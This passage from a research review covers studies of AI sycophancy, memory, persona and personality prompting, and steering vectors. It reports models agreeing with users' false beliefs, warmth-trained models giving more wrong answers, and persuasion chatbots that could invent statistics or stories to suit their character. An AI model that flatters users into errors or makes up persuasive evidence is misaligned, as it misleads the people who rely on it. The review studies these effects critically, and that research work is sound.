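Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. Users who try to check an answer this way may end up with a worse one.

Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used their benchmark to test five methods that filter or condense memories before the model answers. The stronger methods raised scores by up to 20 percent but lowered recall by up to 8.5 percent. The gentler ones preserved recall but raised scores by at most 6.7 percent.

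In Jain and colleagues' study, neither a chat history nor a memory profile made GPT-5.1 significantly more agreeable, which suggests that the choice of model may matter as much as any of these measures. But newer models can still be too agreeable, since GPT-5.2 did badly on Bensal and colleagues' moral questions.

### Do users' beliefs change?

All of these studies measure what models write, not whether users who read a sycophantic answer become more convinced. Jain and colleagues name this as a question for future work. They mention press reports of extreme cases, including one of a man who became convinced during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. A single case can't show whether memory contributed to his belief.

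Trials with human participants provide some evidence, though they vary the chatbot's manner rather than its memory. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The main conclusion was that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it.

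That comparison probably overstates the effect of sycophancy. The second version had to disapprove rather than stay neutral, so some of the difference may come from people reacting to criticism. However, the researchers found that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did, so that version is fairly close to what people normally get.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used a better range of comparisons: an objective assistant, an ordinary one, and two that were mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each participant discussed a topic with one assistant, for an average of 3.4 exchanges. Participants rated the objective assistant lowest on respect, at 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. Their agreement with the statement under discussion shifted 0.36 points further downward with the objective assistant than with the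 ordinary one (0.16 to 0.56).

Confidence, however, rose by about the same amount with every assistant, an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale (P = 0.298 for the difference between assistants). This is evidence against the idea that sycophancy makes people more confident, at least in a conversation this short. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies by Rathje and others and by Sharma and others in which sycophantic tendencies did increase people's confidence. The effect may depend on the task, or take more than three or four exchanges to appear.

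Memory can make a model more agreeable, and this plausibly entrenches its user's opinions, but the evidence for each step comes from separate experiments. Researchers could test both steps together by adding memory to an existing design. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, compares an ordinary and a more sycophantic chatbot with a control group and measures people's confidence in the option they were already leaning toward. If half of the ordinary chatbots also had a stored note of that leaning, any extra rise in their users' confidence would be due to the memory.

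## How is a personality given to a model, and does it take hold?

Developers can fairly reliably change how a model sounds, but people don't always perceive the intended personality. In a study of charity chatbots, nearly nine in ten people could tell an optimistic chatbot from a pessimistic one, but only about six in ten could tell an authoritative one from a submissive one. The methods used to give a model a personality also tend to change other things, such as its accuracy or the kind of evidence it offers, and these could affect persuasion by themselves.

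### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can give a model a role description, such as "You are a patient schoolteacher," and leave it to work out how such a person would talk. The developer then has little control over how strong the personality is, and the model may fill the gaps with stereotypes. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) review earlier studies in which models with personas repeatedly associated women with jobs such as illustrator, or wrote more harmful text than usual.

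A developer can instead describe the traits directly, with adjectives that psychologists link to the Big Five, such as "talkative" for extraversion. Most researchers have used adjectives only to set a trait high or low. According to Rahman and Desai, Serapio-García and others used a set of 104 adjectives to set a single trait at nine different levels, but they evaluated only the lowest and highest levels when setting all five traits together.

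More detailed prompts also specify words and sentence forms. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) took the rules for the charity chatbots in *The Bots of Persuasion* from research with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as positive emotion. People of high rank tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and to ask fewer questions, so the prompts told the authoritative chatbots to do the same. They told the submissive ones to say "I" often, ask questions and sound hesitant.

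### Setting all five traits at once

Rahman and Desai combined adjectives and style rules in a method they call Trait Modulation Keys. They wrote two blocks of text for each of five traits at each level (low, medium or high), 30 blocks in all. In each pair, the personality key describes the character and the style cues key contains rules for how to write. To build a personality, a developer chooses a level for each trait and pastes the ten matching blocks into the system prompt.

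The personality key for high agreeableness begins "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm." Its style cues key has ten rules, including these:

- Use polite and empathetic phrases often, such as "happy to help."
- Thank or praise the user when appropriate.
- Soften suggestions with words like "perhaps."
- Ask permission before correcting the user.
- Avoid absolute statements.

The medium level was harder to describe because psychologists have no standard adjectives for it, so Rahman and Desai based their descriptions of it on research about people with average or flexible traits.

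Three levels of five traits give 3⁵ = 243 possible personalities. GPT-4o answered a 20-item Big Five questionnaire under each one. Scores ran from 1 to 5, where anything below 2.33 counted as low and anything above 3.67 as high. Of the 1,215 trait scores, 1,122 (92.3 percent) fell in the intended band.

All 93 misses were at the medium level. A third of the scores, or 405, had a medium target, so the success rate for that level was:

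(405 − 93) / 405 = 77%

The low and high scores always fell within their intended bands. Some medium scores fell outside theirs, but by at most half a point, so the method produces a middle setting, though less precisely than a low or high one.

For their study of travel planning, Rahman and Desai gave each of three chatbots a single level for all five personality traits. They argue that traits tend to go together in people, so uniform profiles are more realistic than arbitrary mixtures. But the chatbot set to the low level was unimaginative, disorganized, withdrawn, unfriendly and anxious, so comparing it with the others cannot show which of these traits mattered.

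### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning builds the personality into the model, so developers no longer have to describe it in the prompt. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly without changing its meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Developers can adjust the strength of the personality only roughly, by training for longer or shorter. In this study, warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off.

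A steering vector offers finer control. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which software adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, computed theirs from 1,000 short statements for each trait, such as "I like to see the best in others." Half expressed the trait and half its opposite. They recorded the model's average activations for each half:

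vector = (average for trait − average for opposite) / 2

steered activations = original activations + strength × vector

A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it toward the opposite trait. The strength can be set to any value in between, which allows finer control than a list of adjectives.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, checked a scale of steering strengths with people before using it in a four-week trial. Their vector raised or lowered Llama-3.1-70B's tendency to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have had experiences. In a test with 297 people, this behavior increased linearly as the strength went from −1 to +1, with no significant loss of coherence.

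Kirk and colleagues chose a vector partly because users' instructions are less likely to override a vector than a prompt. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode its vectors for the Big Five traits. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues trained their vector for its purpose, whereas the Big Five vectors were averages over many questionnaire items and characters.

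Researchers also disagree about whether prompts or vectors produce more of the intended trait. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B express particular emotions. A prompt with examples succeeded in 87 percent of free-text answers, against about 75 percent for the best vectors that kept the text readable. A stronger vector reached 92 percent, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 out of 5. Blas and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, tested a much wider range of vector strengths and found the opposite for the Big Five personality traits. Their vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. Software did the scoring in both studies, so it is unclear which method a human reader would notice more.

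### Whether people notice

Genç and colleagues ran the most informative manipulation check. Their eight GPT-4o chatbots asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity, and each combined an attitude (optimistic or pessimistic), a degree of authority (authoritative or submissive) and a reasoning style (rational or emotional). In a separate group of 193 people, each person talked to one chatbot for three minutes and then tried to identify its three traits. "I am not sure" counted as a wrong answer. Overall, people correctly identified the attitude 88.6 percent of the time, the reasoning style 73.6 percent and the authority 59.1 percent.

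| Chatbot | Attitude recognized | Authority recognized | Reasoning recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, authoritative, emotional | 96% | 57% | 78% |
| Optimistic, authoritative, rational | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| Optimistic, submissive, emotional | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| Optimistic, submissive, rational | 96% | 23% | 81% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, emotional | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, rational | 65% | 96% | 49% |
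| Pessimistic, submissive, emotional | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, rational | 92% | 58% | 38% |

Some assigned traits clearly failed to take hold, which the averages don't show. Fewer than a quarter of people recognized an optimistic chatbot as submissive when it was meant to be, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. Pessimistic chatbots that were meant to be rational often did not seem so, and Genç and colleagues suggest that talk of loss seems emotional however many statistics come with it.

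An earlier analysis of the chatbots' text had already found that optimistic and pessimistic chatbots differed greatly in tone, but submissive ones differed reliably from authoritative ones only in saying "I" more often. The researchers kept all eight chatbots in the main experiment, where personality had no overall effect on donations. That result is weak evidence about the effect of authority, since many participants probably never perceived the intended difference.

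In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) prompted a version of GPT-5 to be extraverted or introverted, using keywords from a personality questionnaire and cues about language. They used software rather than people to check whether the prompts worked. On that questionnaire, the extraverted version scored 5.00 out of 5 for extraversion and the introverted one 1.27. GPT-5 also judged transcripts of simulated conversations and identified the intended personality in 47 of 50.

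Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how extraverted or introverted the model seemed to participants. The 1,000 participants did notice some difference. They rated the extraverted version warmer (3.42 compared with 3.03 out of 5) and talked to it for slightly longer (6.25 turns compared with 5.68).

The prompt also shifted the other four traits, although the researchers had set out to change only extraversion. The extraverted version scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lower on neuroticism, so participants were comparing two versions that differed in more than extraversion. These traits are correlated in the same directions in people, and the model may have learned the pattern from human writing. Blas and colleagues' steering vectors also shifted several traits together, but in combinations that differ from the usual human ones.

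### The effect of role and style

The same personality prompt can produce a different apparent personality depending on the model's task. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,080 English dialogues generated by GPT-5.2. The prompts gave the model a high level of one personality trait or no trait; the role of a chat partner, salesperson or customer; and an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each rating came from each instruction. The rest came from chance and from combinations of instructions.

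| Expressed trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Asking for a rational style did far more to make the model seem conscientious than asking for conscientiousness did. An emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. If this holds for other models, the rational and emotional charity chatbots probably differed in these traits too.

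The salesperson role made the personalities more alike, except for the neurotic one. A chatbot in a persuasion experiment has a similar job, so its assigned personality may come through less clearly than in casual conversation. However, no people rated these dialogues. A second judging model's ratings correlated strongly with Gemini's for neuroticism (0.90) but only moderately for agreeableness (0.50).

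### Questionnaires and behavior

Several of these checks rely on questionnaires that the model filled in about itself. Such self-reports are a poor test of whether a prompt changes the model's behavior, because a model told "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm" will describe itself as kind however it behaves in conversation.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a model's multiple-choice and free-text answers can differ widely in how often they show an assigned emotion. Given a plain instruction to express an emotion, Llama-3.1-8B chose that emotion on a multiple-choice question every time but expressed it in only 75 percent of its free-text answers. With one of the steering vectors, it expressed the emotion in 73 percent of its free-text answers but chose it on the multiple-choice question less than 2 percent of the time.

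Studies of models' personality traits have found similar gaps. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave stable answers about their traits, but the answers did not consistently predict what the models did in other tasks. This could be because the questions were too general. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested that possibility by turning questionnaire statements into realistic scenarios, so that each question closely matched a behavior. Across 25 models and four traits, the answers still predicted behavior poorly.

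Another possibility is that human trait words don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced them with dimensions drawn from models' behavior, and found that models' answers about themselves matched what they did only on verbosity. It also found that models acting as judges can agree with a model's description of itself when human judges do not, which is a reason for caution about Eder and colleagues' 47 out of 50 and Nagao and colleagues' ratings.

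*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is less pessimistic, arguing that answers and behavior match under some conditions but not others. The two studies of 25 models also mainly compare one model with another, while a persuasion experiment usually compares two prompts for the same model. These studies show that a questionnaire is not enough to establish that Trait Modulation Keys work, but they don't show that the keys fail. The best check is still to ask people who have talked to the model, as Genç and colleagues did.

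### Side effects of a warm personality

Even a personality that people do recognize may change more than the model's manner. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their five warm models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) against the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four:

| Test | Increase in errors, in points |
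|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from original rates of 4 to 35 percent. The article's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models will respond that this does not work, while a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack."

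The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Warmth training also increased sycophancy. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length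 reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects, though accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use training that protects accuracy better. Other traits can have side effects too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a model toward joy made it easier to mislead with false premises and less careful about privacy.

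### What else changes with the personality

These side effects make it hard to credit a persuasion result to personality alone. Suppose a warm assistant persuades Ines to support the bus tax and a neutral one doesn't. She may have responded to the warmth, but the warm assistant may also have agreed with something false she said, or given her a wrong figure that helped its case. If the warm assistant did worse, its shorter answers might be the reason, since models that make more factual claims tend to be more persuasive.

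Prompts can have the same problem without any training. Genç and colleagues told the rational chatbots to use statistics, the emotional ones to tell personal stories, and the pessimistic ones never to mention hope. All eight could make up realistic data or stories to suit their character. People who talked to different chatbots therefore got different arguments for donating, as well as a different tone. The rules for high agreeableness in Trait Modulation Keys are milder, but they discourage absolute statements, and that could weaken an argument.

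Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the arguments in advance, as Yazan and colleagues did when they added praise and emojis to an otherwise identical case. This isolates the effect of manner but leaves out much of a personality's effect in a real product, where the same instruction or training also affects which facts the model mentions and whether it corrects the user. A company deciding whether to release a warmer assistant needs to know the combined effect. Researchers need the narrower experiment to learn whether warmth itself persuades, and they also need to check that participants noticed the warmth.

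## Does a model's personality change what people believe or do?

A model's personality probably doesn't change what people believe or do by much. In the largest experiment on the question, an extraverted version of GPT-5 and an introverted one changed people's opinions by almost exactly the same amount. Pessimistic charity chatbots may have raised slightly more money than optimistic ones, but the difference could be due to chance. People's trust in a model depended much more clearly on whether it shared their opinions than on its personality.

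A persona can combine a manner, a stance and a claimed identity, which might each affect persuasion. For example, an assistant discussing a bus tax might be cheerful or reserved, agree or disagree with the user about the tax, and claim to speak for hospital night staff. Experimenters can change the assistant's manner and keep its arguments much the same, but a new stance needs different arguments, and a claimed identity may make the user more receptive to whatever arguments follow.

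### Extraverted and introverted versions of GPT-5

Eder and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a model's manner changes people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,000 people, representative of the UK population, to one of four versions of GPT-5. The model was either extraverted or introverted, and argued either for or against a position on one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. Conversations lasted three to five minutes. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with four statements about the topic. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

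| Measure | Extraverted version | Introverted version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change toward the model's side | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Perceived persuasiveness (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.37 |

The article says the difference in satisfaction was not significant, but its regression results give a difference of 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.065, which would be highly significant. The extraverted version seems to have been more pleasant to talk to without being more persuasive.

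The opinion scale spans four points, so a change of 0.2 corresponds to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.08 points either side of the difference between the two versions, or 2 points out of 100. The study could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one personal information had in the British conversation experiments, which was 0.43 points out of 100. The result does make a large effect of extraversion unlikely, at least in a single short conversation.

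### Models that agree and models that disagree

The model's stance mattered much more to the ratings. For each point closer their starting opinion was to the model's side, participants trusted the model 0.29 points more when it argued for the position and 0.24 points more when it argued against it. Their ratings of its persuasiveness rose by about the same amount. They also rated the model as warmer and more competent when it shared their opinion.

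People changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them than after talking to one that agreed, although they rated the disagreeing model as less persuasive. When people rate how convincing an argument is, they may largely be reporting whether they like its conclusion.

Eder and colleagues considered whether people who already agreed with the model had no room to move further in its direction. Only 3 percent had reached the end of the scale, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. The researchers suggest that models may be unusually persuasive when they disagree with someone.

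Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. A single answer depends partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading of the question. People who give a strong answer the first time will therefore tend to give a slightly milder one the second time, whether or not they talk to anyone in between. This drift looks like persuasion if the model disagrees with them, but it offsets and hides some of the persuasion if the model agrees.

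The published regression makes it possible to estimate how much drift would be needed. It predicts these changes for people who start one point from the middle:

| Starting opinion | Model argues | Predicted change toward the model |
|---|---|---|
| In favor (+1) | For | 0.00 |
| In favor (+1) | Against | 0.32 |
| Opposed (−1) | Against | 0.11 |
| Opposed (−1) | For | 0.38 |

Suppose that all of these people would have drifted 0.15 points toward the middle without any conversation. Correcting for this means adding 0.15 to the change when the model agreed and subtracting 0.15 when it disagreed:

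agreeing models: (0.00 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.15) / 2 ≈ 0.20

disagreeing models: (0.32 − 0.15 + 0.38 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.20

The advantage of disagreement would disappear. A drift of this size would be fairly ordinary for a four-question scale, although people who answer the same questions twice in ten minutes may remember their first answers and give more similar ones the second time.

A control group would settle the question, but the experiment had none. Moore and colleagues did include control conversations in their experiments, and found that models persuaded people significantly more than the control conversations did, in both speech and text.

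The missing control group matters less for the other results. Among participants who began neutral, those who heard the case for a position ended up 0.40 points higher than those who heard the case against it, so GPT-5 clearly persuaded people. Eder and colleagues also assigned the extraverted and introverted versions at random, so any drift should have affected both groups equally.

### Matching the model's personality to the user's

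Earlier research on computer characters is mixed on whether it helps to match a character's personality to the user's. People often like others who resemble them, so an introverted assistant might suit an introverted user. According to Rahman and Desai's review, Nass and Lee found that people liked a computer more when its personality matched theirs. Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer a character with a complementary personality, and a later study of a health chatbot found no significant benefit from matching.

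In Eder and colleagues' experiment, matching the model's personality to the participant's did not affect opinion change, and it seems to have lowered trust among introverts. Their regression implies that someone one point toward the introverted end of the personality scale would trust the introverted version 0.30 points less than the extraverted one. Someone one point toward the extraverted end would trust it 0.16 points more. This effect on trust was fairly weak. Introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

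Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, matched all five traits at once and measured a decision. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and no ranking was clearly right. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking the software had assigned in advance.

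GPT-5.4 adapted its style to the Big Five scores of half the participants, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with highly extraverted people, and wrote to the rest in a flat tone. Independently of this, half of the participants received arguments tied to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. Neither kind of personalization changed the ranking it argued for or the evidence it used.

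The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places apart each company was, up to a maximum of 4. On average, participants moved 1.22 toward GPT-5.4's ranking when its style matched their personality and 1.25 when its tone was flat. They moved 1.48 with tailored arguments and 0.98 without them.

Matching may have made people more likely to reconsider. About 53 percent changed their ranking in some way, compared with 41 percent of those who got the flat tone, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

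The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from matching, since a rough interval for the effect runs from 0.43 less movement toward the model to 0.37 more. Participants also barely noticed the matching. They rated how much the style was adapted to them at 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the flat tone. And because the comparison was with a flat tone rather than a mismatched personality, the experiment can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of having a personality at all.

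The benefit of tailored arguments is also less certain than the rankings suggest. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailoring made almost no difference to how far these ratings shifted toward GPT-5.4's preferences (27.6 points compared with 27.4). A small change in opinion may be enough to make someone swap the ranks of two companies they consider almost equally good.

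As in the experiment with GPT-5, the people who started furthest from the model's view moved the most toward it but rated its advice as less correct. The movement is hard to interpret here too, because anyone who began with GPT-5.4's ranking could not move any closer, and people who began far from it would tend to get closer even if they reshuffled the companies at random.

### Pessimistic chatbots and donations

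In the main experiment, Genç and colleagues asked 360 people from the EU and the UK to each talk to one of the eight charity chatbots for three minutes. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give to the charity. In a second question, they divided €10 between this charity and one they already liked.

Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities (P = 0.07). The differences were borderline significant when people divided the money between two charities (P = 0.05), but no two chatbots differed reliably.

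If anything, pessimistic chatbots raised more than optimistic ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This result was also borderline (P = 0.05), and the chatbot's attitude accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in donations. The chatbot's reasoning style and authority made no detectable difference, and many people had misjudged its authority in the manipulation check.

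People rated the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence. People also felt worse after talking to them. Genç and colleagues suggest that some people gave money to relieve their bad mood (negative-state relief), but they did not test this.

Their other results fit this explanation rather poorly. Across all participants, those in a better mood gave more. So did those who trusted the chatbot or thought it competent: each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. If trust and competence really caused donations at these rates, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised less money per person:

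(−0.22 × €0.97) + (−0.37 × €0.92) ≈ −€0.55

The other chatbots raised at least as much money as the optimistic ones. Something else about them may have made up the difference, possibly their arguments, which differed along with their tone. Or the correlations between ratings and donations may mostly reflect that generous people also give higher ratings.

The experiment could only detect fairly large effects. For a comparison of two equal groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly:

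2.8 × √(2 / people per group) standard deviations

Each chatbot had 42 to 46 participants. With 45 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.59 standard deviations. If donations had a standard deviation of €3, for example, one chatbot would have to raise about €1.80 more per person than another for the difference to be detectable. When all pessimistic chatbots are compared with all optimistic ones, there are about 180 people on each side, and the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.30 standard deviations, or €0.90 in this example. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group.

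Genç and colleagues argue that their experiment was large enough and that its design may have weakened the effects. But they chose the number of participants to detect a medium effect, and the effect of a chatbot's manner could easily be smaller. The money was also virtual, so giving it away cost participants nothing. The study therefore doesn't show that personality has no effect on donations, and its result for pessimism should be tested in a larger experiment with real money.

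### Political identity as a persona

A persona can also be a political identity. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages as a partisan Democrat, as a partisan Republican, or without a role. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations as a solution to illegal immigration, and the claim that US elections are rigged. The 4,955 participants were Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. A control group read no messages, and everyone else read one message of roughly 190 words on each issue.

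Messages written in the role of the reader's own party had no clear advantage over messages written without a role. They were 1.23 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when they argued for a position (P = 0.258) and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against it (P = 0.244). The two differences average close to zero, with a rough interval, calculated from the P values, of plus or minus 1.5 points.

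Messages in the role of the reader's party were also not significantly more persuasive overall than messages in the role of the opposing party. But messages saying that elections are rigged were 4.26 points more persuasive in the role of the reader's party than in the role of the opposing one, and the difference was 3.69 points for messages against vaccine mandates. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

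In the vaccine case, messages written in the role of the reader's own party did no better than messages written without a role, so the gap arose mainly because messages in the opposing party's role did badly. This resembles the earlier finding that messages tailored to a false profile did worse than generic ones. It suggests that sounding like the other side may hurt a message more than sounding like the reader's side helps it, though two exceptions among six comparisons are weak evidence.

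In this experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to choose arguments that a partisan would find persuasive, but not to reveal its assigned party or refer openly to liberals or conservatives. The experiment therefore did not test an openly claimed identity, and participants correctly identified the party only 46 percent of the time. The role changed the language and the arguments, much as tailoring a message to the reader's party would. Earlier research had also found no clear benefit when GPT-4 tailored messages that way.

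Hackenburg and colleagues point out that other studies have found open party cues persuasive, so an assistant that declared itself a fellow Republican might have a larger effect. Researchers could test this by adding such a statement to a random half of the messages and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

### Why simulated audiences respond to personality

Personality seems to matter more when language models play both the persuader and the listener. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and three other models personas that combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality trait. Pairs of personas debated 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, taken from Reddit. They started with different views of who was to blame, rated the blame from 1 to 5 after each turn, and stopped when they agreed or after five rounds.

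Ideology and personality influenced the outcome most. Liu and colleagues associate high openness, agreeableness and extraversion with successful persuasion. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, whereas GPT-4's political role had made little difference to human readers.

"Success" is a misleading word here because one of the main measures is how often a debate ends in agreement, which a persona can reach either by persuading its opponent or by giving in. Liu and colleagues note that the personas that agreed most often also tended to be easier to persuade. A second measure, closer to persuasion, is how often a persona finished with its starting answer in debates that ended in agreement. Personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion did better on this measure, almost the reverse of the headline result.

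The simulation also assigns the listener a personality. A listener model instructed to be agreeable will probably agree more, but that is little evidence of whether an agreeable speaker persuades people. In the human experiments, the researchers assigned a personality only to the chatbot.

Simulated listeners may also imitate human behavior as their training text describes it. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports a simulation in which persuasion was weakest when the two personas had nothing in common. The paper uses an effect of similarity to check that the simulation reproduces human social behavior. But a model could produce this pattern without responding to arguments as people do, because its training text may often repeat the claim that people listen to those who resemble them. The human trials of personality matching found no such effect on persuasion.

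*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives direct evidence that models and people respond to different features of an argument. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

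The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their agreement with the real outcomes was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because predicting whether a stranger will change their mind is hard for anyone. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from how people judge them. Averaging several models' answers would not correct this.

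Confident wording made a reply more persuasive to people but not to the models. Words such as "we" and "our" made it less persuasive to the models but had no reliable effect on people. Replies that brought in something new were more persuasive to people, while those that stayed close to the original post were more persuasive to the models. A personality prompt changes many such features at once, so it could easily affect a simulated listener differently from a person.

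All eight models acting as listeners became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster. A simulated effect of personality may therefore depend on the wording of the listener's prompt.

The simulations may still have picked up small effects that the human experiments missed. Researchers can run thousands of simulated debates cheaply, and personas following instructions behave more consistently than people do, so researchers can detect even slight differences. They could check this by having the extraverted and introverted versions of GPT-5 argue with simulated British listeners on the same five topics. If the two versions differed by much more than 2 points out of 100, the simulation would be exaggerating the effect of personality.

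## Do people follow the models they trust?

The evidence so far suggests that trusting a model is only loosely linked to following its advice. Researchers have found several ways to make people trust a model a little more, but none has clearly made people more likely to take its advice. In an experiment with 407 people, more than half of those who had accepted an expert recommendation rejected it after an assistant argued against it. They did so about equally often whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether or not it tailored its explanations to them.

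A friendly personality or a good memory can influence people through trust only if it raises their trust and the added trust makes them follow the model's advice. Several of the studies below test only whether trust rises.

### What raises trust

In the travel-planning study by Rahman and Desai, each of 150 Americans had up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with the low, medium or high version of the chatbot. (The high version was calm, because the fifth trait was emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.)

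| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Humanlikeness (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version did best on all of these and on likeability. One participant called the low version "a little flat," and another compared the high one to "a teenage cheerleader."

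The medium chatbot was rated significantly better than the low one on all six measures, but significantly better than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Rahman and Desai describe this pattern as an inverted U, with ratings highest in the middle and lower at both ends. For trust, the data support only the rise from low to medium. The difference in trust between medium and high was 0.27 points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.379 after correction). With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, roughly twice this size.

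They also measured how close each participant's personality was to the chatbot's:

closeness = 1 − distance / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on the five traits, and it can be at most √80. People whose traits were closer to their chatbot's tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.29.

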